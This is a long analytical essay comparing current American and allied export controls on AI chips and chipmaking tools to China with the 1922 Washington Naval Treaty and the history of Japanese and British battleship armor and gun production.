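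Chinese fabs make these chips on DUV machines by exposing wafers several times. A layer that needs three exposures instead of one occupies a machine for about three times as long, so Chinese chipmakers have compensated by buying many machines. IO+ reports that they spent more than $13 billion on DUV equipment between 2024 and early 2026, and that more than 300 of the machines are thought to be running in Chinese fabs. Even if only half are immersion machines, they outnumber the roughly 130 that ASML plans to make in 2026.

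Sales of finished chips to China have fallen. Nvidia reported revenue of about $17 billion from China in its financial year to January 2025, an average of more than $4 billion a quarter. In the three months to October 2026 it earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips, and it has told investors to expect nothing further. The revenue figures are reliable, but they exclude smuggled chips and chips bought by Chinese companies for use abroad. Beijing's pressure on buyers has also reduced sales, so not all of the decline is due to American controls.

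Estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power depend on what is counted. In 2025 Epoch AI listed about 500 large AI computers from public sources and found about 75 percent of their combined performance in the United States and 15 percent in China. The list covered perhaps 10 to 20 percent of the world's total, and Chinese owners have good reasons not to publicize their machines. Epoch AI later estimated, mainly from chip sales, that five American companies held 71 percent of the world's total, which leaves roughly 29 percent at most for all other owners, including Chinese companies.

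Neither figure shows what China would have had without controls. Chinese companies had the money to buy many more chips and the engineers to use them, so the controls very likely account for a large part of the gap. But American cloud companies were spending more than anyone else and would probably have led anyway.

### Smuggled chips and rented ones

On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Scott's committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (quoted in Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first admission that smugglers were getting Nvidia's chips into China.

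Jensen Huang denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted chips or broken the rules. The senators were particularly interested in Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer. Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, but Megaspeed blocked some of Nvidia's efforts to inspect shipments, according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). The Justice Department is also investigating. Huang's admission that chips were smuggled matters because Nvidia had strong commercial reasons not to make it, but he gave no figure for the smuggling.

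The Center for a New American Security, another Washington research group, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. It relied on press reports and other indirect evidence, and the range is very wide. At the low end, smuggling would matter little, but the middle estimate is 70 percent of what Kessler thought Huawei could make in a year.

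Prosecutions give a firmer minimum. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At around $30,000 a chip, that is about 5,000 chips. On the same day Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people connected with an American server maker over a much larger scheme. They alleged that a Southeast Asian company had bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers and that at least some of them had gone on to China.

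Chinese developers can also rent computing power instead of smuggling chips. Scott complained in his opening statement, reproduced in Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, that they were remotely using American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The November 2026 rule and the AI Overwatch Act are both meant to restrict this. How much Chinese developers rent is even less certain than how much they smuggle, because data centers usually keep their customers' identities confidential.

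For the United States, chip rental is less worrying than smuggling. A rented chip stays outside China, where its owner can stop the service and a government can ask for records, neither of which is possible with a smuggled chip. Nvidia said on 30 November that it would require many cloud customers outside the United States to run software that can track its processors for government audits. If this works, the government would learn more about who has the chips, although the industry had earlier argued that location tracking was untested and might not be feasible.

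### The argument over tighter controls, and CoCom

Supporters of the MATCH Act think DUV machines matter more than finished chips. The advocacy group FDD Action, which backs the bill, calls DUV lithography the "most controllable choke point" for Chinese AI, according to IO+. A lithography machine can print chips for decades, while a smuggled accelerator is useful for a few years. Representative John Moolenaar, one of the sponsors, also argues that China will use ASML's machines to build an industry that eventually pushes ASML out of the market, in which case the Dutch are protecting sales they will lose anyway.

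Critics reply that a ban would hasten this. Without maintenance, Chinese engineers would have strong reason to take their machines apart, modify them and copy them. Chinese toolmakers would gain customers who had preferred ASML, and the revenue would pay for better tools, while the sellers would have less to spend on staying ahead. IO+ estimates that up to $9 billion of ASML's Chinese sales are at risk, of which servicing is only $1 billion to $1.5 billion. JPMorgan expects the controls to cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 percent if they take effect, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026). China provides about 20 percent of the company's sales, so the bank seems to expect ASML to lose roughly half of its business there.

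Both arguments can be true over different periods. A ban would reduce the number of chips China can make while its own tools remain worse, but it would also give China a stronger reason to improve them. The first effect should come sooner. Whether the delay is worth strengthening that incentive depends on how much the next few years of AI development matter and how quickly China can replace the banned tools.

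*Hard Then, Harder Now* finds that export controls tend to spread, and the history of CoCom, the Cold War export-control committee, offers some evidence of this. CoCom's members wanted to restrict strategic goods and leave other trade alone, but American officials kept finding military uses for civilian technology. In the late 1970s the Pentagon drew up a list covering fifteen broad areas and shifted its attention from products to the knowledge needed to make them. An influential 1976 report argued that ordinary use of computers should be controlled because it improved Soviet "cultural preparedness" for advanced technology. The controls on China have spread similarly, from a single type of machine in 2019 to spare parts and rented computing in 2026.

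CoCom's controls also leaked badly. In 1987 American analysts discovered that Soviet submarines had much quieter propellers. Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold the Soviets the milling machinery to make them, violating CoCom's rules. The closest parallel today is a DUV machine rather than a smuggled chip, because the machine can keep making chips. But China bought most of its DUV machines when their sale was legal.

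The economist Philip Hanson concluded that CoCom was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development. *Hard Then, Harder Now* gives more weight to the Soviet economy's failure to spread or improve the good deal of Western technology it obtained. China is much better at both, so the old estimate of a two-to-five-year American lead in electronics probably overstates what the same controls would achieve against China.

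However, the Soviets could look for computers and machine tools among many companies in many countries, whereas only ASML makes EUV machines and only a few firms make high-bandwidth memory. The article describes semiconductors as close to the ideal case for using a chokepoint, but still predicts that the allies will tire of using it. The Dutch campaign against the MATCH Act fits that prediction, although so far the Dutch are only resisting wider controls and have not offered to sell China EUV machines.

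### Rare earths and Chinese retaliation

China has its own chokepoint. It refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets for cars, weapons and industrial machinery. In April 2025, after large American tariff increases, it began requiring export licenses for seven of them. Shipments slowed sharply, and within weeks Ford had to halt production at a Chicago plant.

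In July the United States lifted new restrictions on chip-design software and told Nvidia it could resume H20 sales. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the H20 decision to the agreement on magnets. His statement is unusually direct evidence that China's chokepoint on magnets weakened the American one on chips. It isn't conclusive, because Nvidia had lobbied hard and some officials already believed that selling the H20 would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

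In October 2025, soon after Washington extended its restrictions to many subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, China announced its own version of the American rules on foreign-made goods. Foreign companies would need a Chinese license for certain products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the products' value. Each government suspended its measures for a year in November, after Trump met Xi Jinping, China's president.

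Countries need only small amounts of rare earths by weight, as navies did of nickel, so governments can stockpile them. Many countries also have deposits. But refineries take years to build and few buyers had prepared, so China's leverage was strong in 2025. It should decline if other countries invest in refining.

If the MATCH Act becomes law, ASML might have to break either American law by repairing a machine in China or Chinese law by refusing. Under decrees that China issued in 2026, a foreign company can face severe penalties if it breaks a contract to obey another country's sanctions. IO+ also reports that Beijing is expected to restrict more raw materials if the act becomes law.

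### Which products are chokepoints

EUV machines, immersion DUV machines and finished AI chips meet the four conditions for a chokepoint to different degrees.

| Condition | EUV machines | Immersion DUV machines | Finished AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential | For the newest chips at a competitive cost | Yes | Yes, though developers can rent them |
| Very few producers | Yes, one | Yes, mainly ASML and Nikon | Partly: several designers, but TSMC makes most |
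| Governments can direct supply | Yes, while the Dutch agree | Partly: the allies disagree about how far to go | Partly: smuggling and resale are hard to stop |
| No replacement in time | Holds for now | Weakening | Holds for quantity, but not for supply altogether |

EUV machines come closest to a full chokepoint. No Chinese company sells one, even if reports of an EUV machine in China are correct. China can still make AI chips without EUV, so denying it these machines leaves it with fewer, slower and more expensive chips.

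DUV machines are more important to China's present output, but the allies began restricting them late. China already owns hundreds, and Chinese-made tools are improving. Limiting China's use of DUV machines now depends largely on withholding parts and servicing, so the wording of the MATCH Act's servicing clause matters a great deal. A machine that would run for another ten years with ASML's help might run for only two or three without it, or Chinese technicians might learn to maintain it. Public evidence is insufficient to tell which is more likely.

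Finished chips are the weakest of the three chokepoints, because China designs and makes its own and can get thousands of foreign ones through intermediaries. But a large AI developer needs hundreds of thousands of chips and has to keep replacing them, so controls that can't keep every chip out of China can still limit how much computing power its companies have.

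## China's replacement of foreign chips and tools, compared with Japan's path

How long the controls on China work depends on how quickly Chinese companies can replace what they cannot buy. By late 2026 they had made the most progress in etching and deposition tools and the least in lithography. Japan took 20 to 27 years to supply most of its own heavy guns and armor, with British help for most of that time. China has far more money and engineers than Japan had, but ASML, the supplier it most needs to learn from, cannot sell it the best machines.

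### SMIC's process and Huawei's accelerators

SMIC makes the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's flagship phones, on N+3, its most advanced manufacturing process. *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* (Shilov 2026) finds that N+3 can pack transistors about as densely as TSMC's N6 process, without EUV lithography. TSMC began volume production on N6 in 2020 and the Kirin 9030 appeared in late 2025, so SMIC was about five years behind by this measure. It was further behind on speed and power use. A teardown described in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee 2026) also found that the chip was much less efficient than its foreign competitors.

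SMIC does not publish its yields, the share of chips on a wafer that work. A simple model of yield is

yield = e^(−chip area × defects per unit of area).

At 0.2 defects per square centimeter, the yield is about 82 percent for a phone chip of 1 square centimeter but only 30 percent for an accelerator chip of 6 square centimeters. Success with a phone processor is therefore weak evidence that SMIC can make accelerators cheaply on the same process. The Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in February 2025 that the yield on Huawei's accelerators had risen from 20 percent to about 40 percent in a year. Those chips used an older SMIC process.

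Huawei makes up for slower chips by connecting more of them. The research firm SemiAnalysis calculated in 2025 that Huawei's 384-chip system had about 1.7 times the computing performance of Nvidia's 72-chip system and used nearly four times as much electricity. China can probably supply the electricity. Chip supply is the larger problem, because the system needs more than five times as many chips as Nvidia's and SMIC has trouble making enough.

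Huawei plans to have its next accelerator, the Ascend 960DT, ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, and to release a new generation every year until 2029. These dates come from *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times. The release dates do not show how many chips SMIC will be able to make.

Demand for SMIC's chips is strong. In the third quarter of 2026 its revenue reached a record $3.19 billion, 90.8 percent of it from China, and its profit more than doubled. Another Global Times article, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma 2026), quotes observers who call the switch to Chinese chips irreversible, whether Washington tightens or relaxes its controls. But the AI-related products that SMIC credited for the strong quarter included power-management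 chips, specialty memory and controllers, which are much easier to make than accelerators.

### Memory, etching and deposition

CXMT, China's main maker of ordinary memory chips, announced mass production of its fifth-generation technology in September 2026 and introduced two memory chips of a type mostly used in phones. High-bandwidth memory starts from similar chips, but the maker also has to thin them, stack them and run thousands of connections through the stack. Huawei said in 2025 that it had developed its own high-bandwidth memory for future accelerators, but no Chinese company yet has a measurable share of the high-bandwidth memory market.

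Chinese toolmakers supplied 35 percent of the equipment that Chinese fabs bought in 2025, up from about 10 percent three years earlier, according to industry association figures in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. Their share was above 40 percent in etching and deposition, 25 percent in measurement and inspection, and 18 percent in lithography, where most of their machines were for older chips or packaging. Since the end of 2025, the government has required fabs that add capacity to buy at least half of their new equipment from Chinese suppliers. This gives the toolmakers customers even if their machines are worse, much as the Japanese navy did for the works at Kure.

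Naura, the largest Chinese toolmaker, had revenue of 27.1 billion yuan (about $4 billion) in the first nine months of 2025, more than four times its total for all of 2020. Tom's Hardware is probably wrong to rank Naura fifth in the world for the year, ahead of KLA. KLA sells more than $12 billion of equipment and services a year, and TechInsights ranks it fifth.

In March 2026 the heads of Naura and several other Chinese chip companies, and a co-founder of SMIC, called the country's tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak". They were asking the government to consolidate it, so they had some reason to emphasize its problems. But Naura's chief probably would not have signed the statement if the company thought it had caught up.

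### The first domestic immersion DUV machines

*China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* (The Information, 27 July 2026) reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making immersion DUV machines and planned about five for 2026 and 20 for 2027. *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* (Potkin, Reuters, 28 July 2026) identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. Aishengna had absorbed teams from the older toolmaker SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up with links to Huawei. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and the company had not shown a machine publicly.

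Five machines is about 4 percent of the 130 that ASML planned to make in 2026. If both companies meet their 2027 plans, the share will rise to about 12 percent. The first Chinese machines are going to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT for testing, so the term "mass production" overstates the current stage.

Their performance is also uncertain. The Financial Times compared Yuliangsheng's prototype with a machine that ASML introduced in 2008. Tom's Hardware found no published figures for the new machine's speed or overlay, which is how accurately it lines up one exposure with another. ASML's best immersion machine exposes 330 wafers an hour with an overlay of 2.5 nanometers. Overlay matters especially in China because SMIC relies heavily on multiple exposures.

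Aishengna still imports many critical parts from Japan, and delays at the Japanese suppliers have limited its output this year. New export controls could stop those imports. Chinese companies also have less than 1 percent of the market for the photoresist used in immersion lithography, according to James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*.

In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected China to have immersion DUV machines on a commercial scale in the mid-2030s. A handful of test machines isn't commercial scale, so the July announcement doesn't contradict that forecast, although *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) treats it as an embarrassment. James forecasts the first viable Chinese machine capable of 7-nanometer production for 2038. Caution is reasonable because SMEE announced a 28-nanometer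 immersion machine in 2023 that no fab ever used.

China also needs many machines to replace the foreign ones it already has. If 150 of the DUV machines in Chinese fabs are immersion models, replacing them at 20 a year would take seven and a half years, even if each Chinese machine did as much work as the one it replaced. A ban on servicing ASML's machines could therefore reduce Chinese output well after China's own machines start working.

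### EUV and the power of the light source

A team in Shenzhen built a prototype EUV machine in early 2025, according to Reuters's *Beijing's secret project recruits ex-Western engineers to reverse-engineer EUV chips* (December 2025). The team included former ASML engineers who had copied the company's technology, and the prototype filled nearly an entire factory floor. According to Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025), some of the engineers worked under false names, and the team used parts from older ASML machines. By August 2026 the machine could produce EUV light but had not exposed a wafer. The government wants it to make chips by 2028, but Reuters's sources thought 2030 was more realistic.

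In October 2026 Langdao Silex, a start-up with roots at Tsinghua University, displayed a separate EUV light source in Shanghai, with a listed output of more than 15 watts. Exhibition staff said that 90 percent of the source was Chinese-made and that mass production was three to five years away, according to a Shanghai news report from 上观新闻, *上观：中国极紫外光源样机国产化率达90%，目前距离量产还需3—5年*. That estimate covers only the light source. A complete machine also needs mirrors, a vacuum system and stages that position the wafer to within a few nanometers.

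Source power matters because photoresist needs a certain dose of light energy on each square centimeter before the pattern forms:

exposure time = dose × exposed area / light power at the wafer.

Half the power therefore means twice the exposure time. A more sensitive photoresist would reduce the dose needed, but only so far. Each EUV photon carries about 14 times as much energy as a DUV photon, so the same dose contains far fewer photons. If the dose is too low, random differences in where the photons land leave gaps and rough edges in the pattern.

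ASML had meant to bring extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography into production around 2010, but it took almost a decade longer, mainly because the light sources were too weak. The first production source delivered about 250 watts, enough for about 125 wafers an hour, according to Bits&Chips, a Dutch technology magazine. ASML's best industrial source now produces 600 watts.

If the number of wafers exposed per hour is proportional to the light source's power, a 15-watt source can expose 7.5 wafers an hour. A hypothetical fab that processes 50,000 wafers a month and uses EUV for 20 layers on each would need a million exposures a month. Running day and night, it would need about 11 machines at 125 wafers an hour, or about 185 at 7.5. ASML's machines cost about $250 million each, according to TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'*. At that price, the 185 machines would cost $46 billion,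 compared with under $3 billion for the 11.

The comparison is rough because Langdao gives 15 watts as a minimum and does not say where in the system it measured the light, as EconoTimes points out in *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai*. Langdao's source may be about as efficient as ASML's. It turns about 1.5 percent of its 1,000-watt laser's power into EUV, close to the ratio for ASML's source with its 40-kilowatt laser. The difficulty is making the system about 40 times as powerful and keeping it running. Langdao claims more than 100 hours (about four days) of continuous operation, but chipmakers want machines that run for months. A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts with a source that uses an electrical discharge as well as a laser.

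*China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that experts doubt China can develop a viable EUV machine within ten years. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, suspects that China publicizes its prototypes partly to persuade the United States that export restrictions are futile. Kim Hyung-joon, another Korean professor, notes that state-backed projects also need to show results to attract money. These motives don't mean the prototypes are fake, but they are reasons to wait until the machines have processed wafers before judging them.

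### How the two paths compare

| Measure | Japan: heavy guns | China: lithography |
|---|---|---|
| Years elapsed | 14 from first study to first ship, 27 to mainly domestic supply | Immersion DUV: 24 from SMEE's founding to first production. EUV: no chips yet |
| Teachers | Armstrong and Vickers, willingly | Former ASML employees and ASML machines |
| Volume | Most of about 100 14-inch guns | About five immersion DUV machines in 2026 |
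| Target | From 12-inch to 16-inch guns, 1907–20 | From 250-watt to 600-watt EUV sources, 2018–26 |

China looks much slower than Japan if we count from SMEE's founding in 2002. But counting from 2022, when Yuliangsheng started, gives four years to first production, similar to the four to seven years Japan took between funding a plant and completing the first ship. Both of these shorter counts leave out years of earlier training.

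The biggest difference is that Japan could turn to Armstrong when Krupp refused to teach it, whereas China has no other manufacturer to learn EUV from if ASML refuses. China has therefore hired former ASML employees, including Lin Nan, who worked there from 2015 to 2021 and leads one of the Chinese light-source teams. Engineers can also take apart the older machines, though they can learn little from a dismantled mirror about how ZEISS polished it.

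Chinese fabs bought DUV machines legally, and their staff worked beside ASML's service engineers for years. They now also use independent technicians and gray-market parts to keep older machines running. They have had no such experience with EUV, which is one reason to expect EUV to take China longer than DUV did, even with a larger budget.

Production volume was less of an obstacle for Japan than it is for China. The three Kongō-class ships Japan built at home were a major addition to its fleet, and it mattered little that they took slightly longer to build than the British one. A lithography machine has to expose thousands of wafers a week, year after year, at a cost a chipmaker can afford. JPMorgan's analysts made a similar point about Aishengna, warning that building a handful of machines is very different from making tools that work reliably in high-volume manufacturing.

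Japan's battleship Nagato entered service with 16-inch guns in 1920, and two years later the Washington Treaty made 16 inches the limit, so Japan no longer had to keep up with larger guns. ASML faces no such limit on the power of its EUV light sources. It first demonstrated its 1,000-watt source in April 2025, according to ASML's *Our business strategy*. If China reaches 250 watts in 2030, it will match ASML's 2018 source just as ASML introduces one four times as powerful.

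Like Japan, which built its first modern battlecruisers partly from imported materials, China is now assembling DUV machines from Japanese parts.

### Years or a permanent advantage

One argument is that export controls can only delay China by some years, because a rich country with good engineers can build every part of an EUV machine. ASML took more than two decades to develop the technology and spent over €6 billion on research during 17 of those years. China's latest national chip fund has $47.5 billion, and Chinese engineers can skip many of the approaches that failed. The controls have also given Chinese toolmakers customers who once preferred foreign machines. Japan's experience supports this view, as does Germany's return to building battleships after the Treaty of Versailles.

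ASML's lead could be permanent even if China succeeds with each generation of machines. China could still be ten or fifteen years late every time, because ASML has more experience, better suppliers and the revenue to keep improving. An analyst cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* puts China where ASML was in 2004. At ASML's pace, China would reach volume production around 2040. A temporary delay can also have permanent effects. Japan's first home-made battleship guns came too late for its war with Russia. If the countries with the most computing power make decisive advances in AI in the next few years, Chinese EUV machines in the 2030s may also come too late.

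The best test of these views is whether China's lag shrinks from one generation of machine to the next. In 2008, ASML introduced the immersion machine that most resembles China's, and China might have a comparable one in volume production by 2028, a lag of about 20 years. Fabs began using ASML's EUV machines for volume production in 2018. If Chinese fabs do the same with a domestic machine in 2030, the lag will be 12 years and China will clearly be catching up. If that takes until 2038, the lag will still be 20 years, and the foreign advantage will have lasted even though China eventually obtained every machine denied to it.

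Useful evidence should arrive earlier, in 2027, when it will become clear whether Aishengna can deliver close to 20 machines. The fabs that receive them will learn how many good wafers the machines produce. The source of the parts will matter as much as the number of machines, since the kind of controls that stopped ASML's scanners could also stop a Chinese scanner that needs Japanese components.

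## Whether industrial concentration helped the Washington Treaty

The great powers could not deny one another battleships, but these ships may still have been easier to limit by agreement because so few states and firms could build them. A treaty among a few states might cover most of the world's building capacity. A country that could outbuild the others might use that ability to bargain. Once orders stopped, specialized works might close, which would slow any return to building. All of this happened to some extent after 1921, but it seems to have resulted more from the small number of great powers, and from American wealth, than from the small number of armor and gun firms.

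### Five signatures and the supplier clauses

Eight great powers were building capital ships in 1914. According to a U.S. Naval Institute article, only five great powers remained in 1921, after Germany and Austria-Hungary lost the war and Russia fell into civil war. Those five signed the Washington Treaty, and the Treaty of Versailles already restricted Germany. Austria-Hungary's shipyards at Trieste now belonged to Italy, and its armor and gun works were in landlocked Czechoslovakia. The main exception was Spain, which had built three small dreadnoughts, but with a great deal of help from British firms.

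It helped that five governments controlled nearly all of the yards. But the number of signatures needed depended on how many states could build battleships, not on how many firms each state had, so the treaty would still have needed five if every member had had 50 armor makers. The number of powers had also fallen from eight to five because of the war, not because of any change in how armor was made.

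The difficulty of making heavy guns and armor probably did help the treaty by keeping new competitors out. Japan took at least 20 years, with British teaching, to supply most of its own. A newcomer that started in 1922 and learned at the same speed would have reached that stage in 1942 at the earliest, more than five years after the treaty expired. The members could therefore stop building without much fear that a new naval power would overtake them.

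A country outside the treaty could still have bought battleships from a member's yards, as Brazil had done. Four articles in the treaty text printed in Foreign Relations of the United States deal with this and related problems. The treaty does not state their purposes, so those given in the table are inferences.

| Article | Rule | Likely purpose |
|---|---|---|
| XV | A warship built in a member's territory for an outsider must stay within the treaty's limits on size and guns | To stop outsiders from buying ships larger than the members could own |
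| XVI | The member must promptly report the contract date, the keel date, and the ship's displacement and main dimensions | To let the other members check Article XV and plan for the new ship |
| XVII | A member at war may not use warships that it is building, or has built but not delivered, for another state | To stop members from keeping a hidden reserve in their yards |
| XVIII | A member may not give, sell or otherwise transfer a warship to a foreign navy | To stop members from passing surplus ships to friends |

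Article XVII closed a serious loophole by barring members at war from taking over warships built in their yards for other countries. Without it, a member could have built four battleships for a friendly country outside the treaty during the ten-year building holiday and taken them when war began, much as Britain took the two Ottoman ships in 1914. A member could suspend most of its treaty obligations in a war that threatened its naval security, but not Article XVII or the ban on turning scrapped ships back into warships.

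Article XV limited the size of an outsider's ships but not their number, so Brazil could have ordered ten 35,000-ton battleships from British yards without breaking any rule. The clauses also covered only ships, so a member could sell an outsider armor plate, heavy guns, turrets, drawings or the services of its engineers. Italy could not have built the 42,000-ton battleship that Ansaldo designed for the Soviet Union, but it was free to hand over the plans in 1936. Current chip controls are much broader in this respect, since they cover the machines, software and skilled help that a country needs to make its own chips.

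Non-signatories do not appear to have ordered any capital ships from signatories while the treaty was in force, so Article XV was never seriously tested. The five signatories stopped being the only major powers planning capital ships in 1935, when Hitler renounced the limits in the Treaty of Versailles and Stalin began planning a battleship fleet.

### How the capacity to outbuild shaped the ratio

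By 1921 the United States was partway through a large building program that Congress had approved in 1916. Japan had planned a fleet of eight battleships and eight battlecruisers, all less than eight years old. Britain's plans were more modest, although it had ordered four very large battlecruisers. Hughes opened the conference by proposing that all three countries give up their unfinished ships and many older ones. The figures come from Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012), except for the last row, which is from the treaty.

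| | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ships ordered or under construction to give up | 15 | 4 | 7 |
| Planned ships to give up | None listed | None listed | 8 |
| Older ships to give up | 15 | 19 | 10 |
| Total tonnage in Hughes's proposal | 846,000 | 583,000 | 449,000 |
| Total tonnage in the final agreement | 771,000 | 591,000 | 415,000 |
| Tonnage kept at first | 500,650 | 580,450 | 301,320 |

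Hughes was offering to stop a program that neither rival could match. *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition* (Maurer and Maurer, 2023) quotes Austen Chamberlain, the British finance minister, who had "little doubt" that the richer United States would win a race. Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, Japan's navy minister and chief delegate, thought Japan was "simply not up to it". A month before the conference, President Warren Harding told a friendly journalist that he would first talk sweetly to the other powers and, if they refused to agree, tell them that "if it's a race, then the United States is going to go to it".

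Britain and Japan were also short of money. British economic output fell by 9.7 percent in 1921, a drop not matched until 2020. *Planning and Profits* (Miller 2015), a doctoral thesis on British naval suppliers, reports that interest on war debt took up 40 percent of government spending over the decade to 1929. British naval spending had already fallen from £156.5 million in 1919–20 to £80.8 million in 1921–22. Japan had increased its naval budget almost fivefold between 1917 and 1921. When the American invitation arrived, Katō said that Japan had no chance of completing its planned fleet and that he wanted to scrap the plan.

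The clearest evidence that American capacity affected the ratio is the argument over Japan's share. Japan wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage, and Hughes offered 60 percent. On a base of 525,000 tons, the difference was 52,500 tons, or one and a half of the largest new battleships the treaty allowed. *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary of the 1922 Washington Naval Conference* (Costlow, 2022) quotes the reply Katō received when he consulted senior naval officials in Tokyo. They considered 70 percent "absolutely mandatory", but accepted a lower ratio because they expected a much fiercer race if the talks failed, and Japan could not match American numbers. Katō even saw an advantage in the lower ratio, since the treaty would limit the United States to ten ships for every six of Japan's.

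American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic cables, which confirmed press reports that Japan would accept 60 percent if it got other concessions. Japan got two of them. It kept the new battleship Mutsu, which Hughes had wanted scrapped, and the three main powers agreed not to fortify many of their Pacific islands further. The limit on fortifications made it much harder for an American fleet to fight near Japan, and the Japanese navy probably valued that limit more than another battleship and a half.

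The final ratio was also close to what the three navies already had. The encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty* puts Japan's capital-ship strength at 55 percent of America's when the talks began, and its economy at 18 percent of America's. If the ratio had followed economic capacity, Japan would have received far less than 60 percent. To maintain 60 percent in an open race, with similar costs, Japan would have had to spend about 3.3 times the share of its income that the United States spent on battleships. American capacity therefore explains why Japan settled for less than it wanted, but the ratio came mostly from the ships already afloat and the bargain over island bases.

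This bargaining strength depended far more on national income than on how concentrated the armor industry was. At the end of the war, Britain's five armor firms could make about 60,000 tons of plate a year, enough for a dozen ships with as much armor as HMS Dreadnought. Britain still accepted equality with the United States because it could not afford to keep those plants busy.

The American threat was less certain than it looked. Senator William Borah had led a campaign to cut naval spending, and Congress might have refused to finish the program. Maurer and Maurer think that a British or Japanese refusal would have let Harding get the money from Congress, which is plausible but was never tested. Costlow argues both that American capacity made the other powers negotiate and that the treaty mostly confirmed cuts governments had already decided on. These claims are in some tension, because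 governments that could not afford their own programs needed less of a threat to give them up. Britain and Japan probably wanted a treaty because they were short of money, and accepted these terms because of American capacity.

By the 1930s, Japanese naval leaders no longer believed that American industrial strength would matter, because they doubted that American politicians would pay to use it.

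### The decline of British armor and gun capacity

The end of the battleship orders hurt British industry almost immediately. Miller calculates that shipyards had nearly £12 million of naval work in hand before the negotiations and only £721,000 six months after the treaty was signed, a fall of 94 percent. One capital-ship order in 1922 would have kept a yard busy until 1926.

The armor and gun works had no civilian orders to fall back on. Their capacity shrank much more than the shipyards' did, according to Hornby's *Factories and Plant* (1958), a volume of the British official war history.

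| | Before the treaty | Between the wars |
|---|---|---|
| Firms making heavy armor | 5 | 3 |
| Armor capacity, tons a year | About 60,000 | 18,000 at most |
| Main makers of heavy guns | At least 4 | 3 |
| Makers of heavy gun mountings | 3 | 1 |

The number of armor firms fell from five to three mainly through mergers. By 1933 Vickers, Armstrong and Cammell Laird had combined their armor businesses in the English Steel Corporation, John Brown's had become part of Firth-Brown, and Beardmore survived in reduced form. The Admiralty gave Vickers-Armstrongs a monopoly on heavy mountings so that the firm would keep its specialized plant. The Coventry Ordnance Works had gone out of business.

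Estimates of armor capacity at its lowest point differ. Hornby says the Admiralty paid three firms to keep the 18,000 tons of capacity, but adds that the plants turned out to be capable of less. Usable capacity may have fallen to about 3,500 tons a year in the late 1920s, with much of the 18,000 tons added only after 1931. At 3,500 tons a year, Britain would have needed about 17 months to make the armor for one ship like HMS Dreadnought.

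The Admiralty knew it was losing armor-making capacity and tried to slow the decline. In November 1926 Leslie Hore-Belisha, a member of Parliament, asked what it was doing for the armor makers, now that the treaty had left four of the five plants idle. William Bridgeman, the First Lord, answered that each maker received a share of the orders, at prices that allowed for the higher cost of small quantities (Hansard (1926)).

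Shipbuilders responded to the shortage of work by fixing prices. In 1926 some of them secretly formed the Warshipbuilders' Committee, which eventually had 13 member companies and agreed on bids for naval contracts. By the 1930s, in Miller's view, it was one of the most sophisticated profiteering groups of its time. The Admiralty did not shut it down until 1941. The treaty had therefore strengthened the suppliers' power over price while reducing their business.

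The decline also had causes other than the treaty. British steel exports were falling, and wartime expansion had left the industry with far too many furnaces, as *Continuity and Change in the Sheffield Armaments Industry 1919-1930* explains. The British Treasury also resisted naval spending that the treaty allowed. Miller's later book, also called *Planning and Profits*, blames this resistance for the loss of much private manufacturing capability before 1931. Britain would probably have closed some armor plants in the 1920s even without the treaty, though perhaps not as many.

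### Rearmament and the Czech armor

When Britain began to rearm in the mid-1930s, it could not quickly restore what it had lost. A heavy turret mounting took three years to make, and the country had only half the capacity it needed. Armor requirements were rising toward 60,000 tons a year by Hornby's figures, or about 42,000 by a lower estimate. All the works that made 14-inch and 16-inch guns had trouble starting production, and Hornby writes that the art of making them "had almost been lost".

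Skilled workers were often harder to find than machines. By early 1938 gun mountings were running at least three months late, and the Admiralty eventually rearranged its whole building schedule around them. The battleship King George V entered service in late 1940, almost four years after work began in January 1937. Thunderer had taken about 26 months before the First World War. King George V was much larger and more complicated, so the industry's decline explains only part of the difference.

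The shortage also explains why Britain ordered just over 12,500 tons of Czech armor in 1938, about three and a half years' output at the lowest estimate of British capacity. About 10,000 tons had arrived when war broke out in September 1939.

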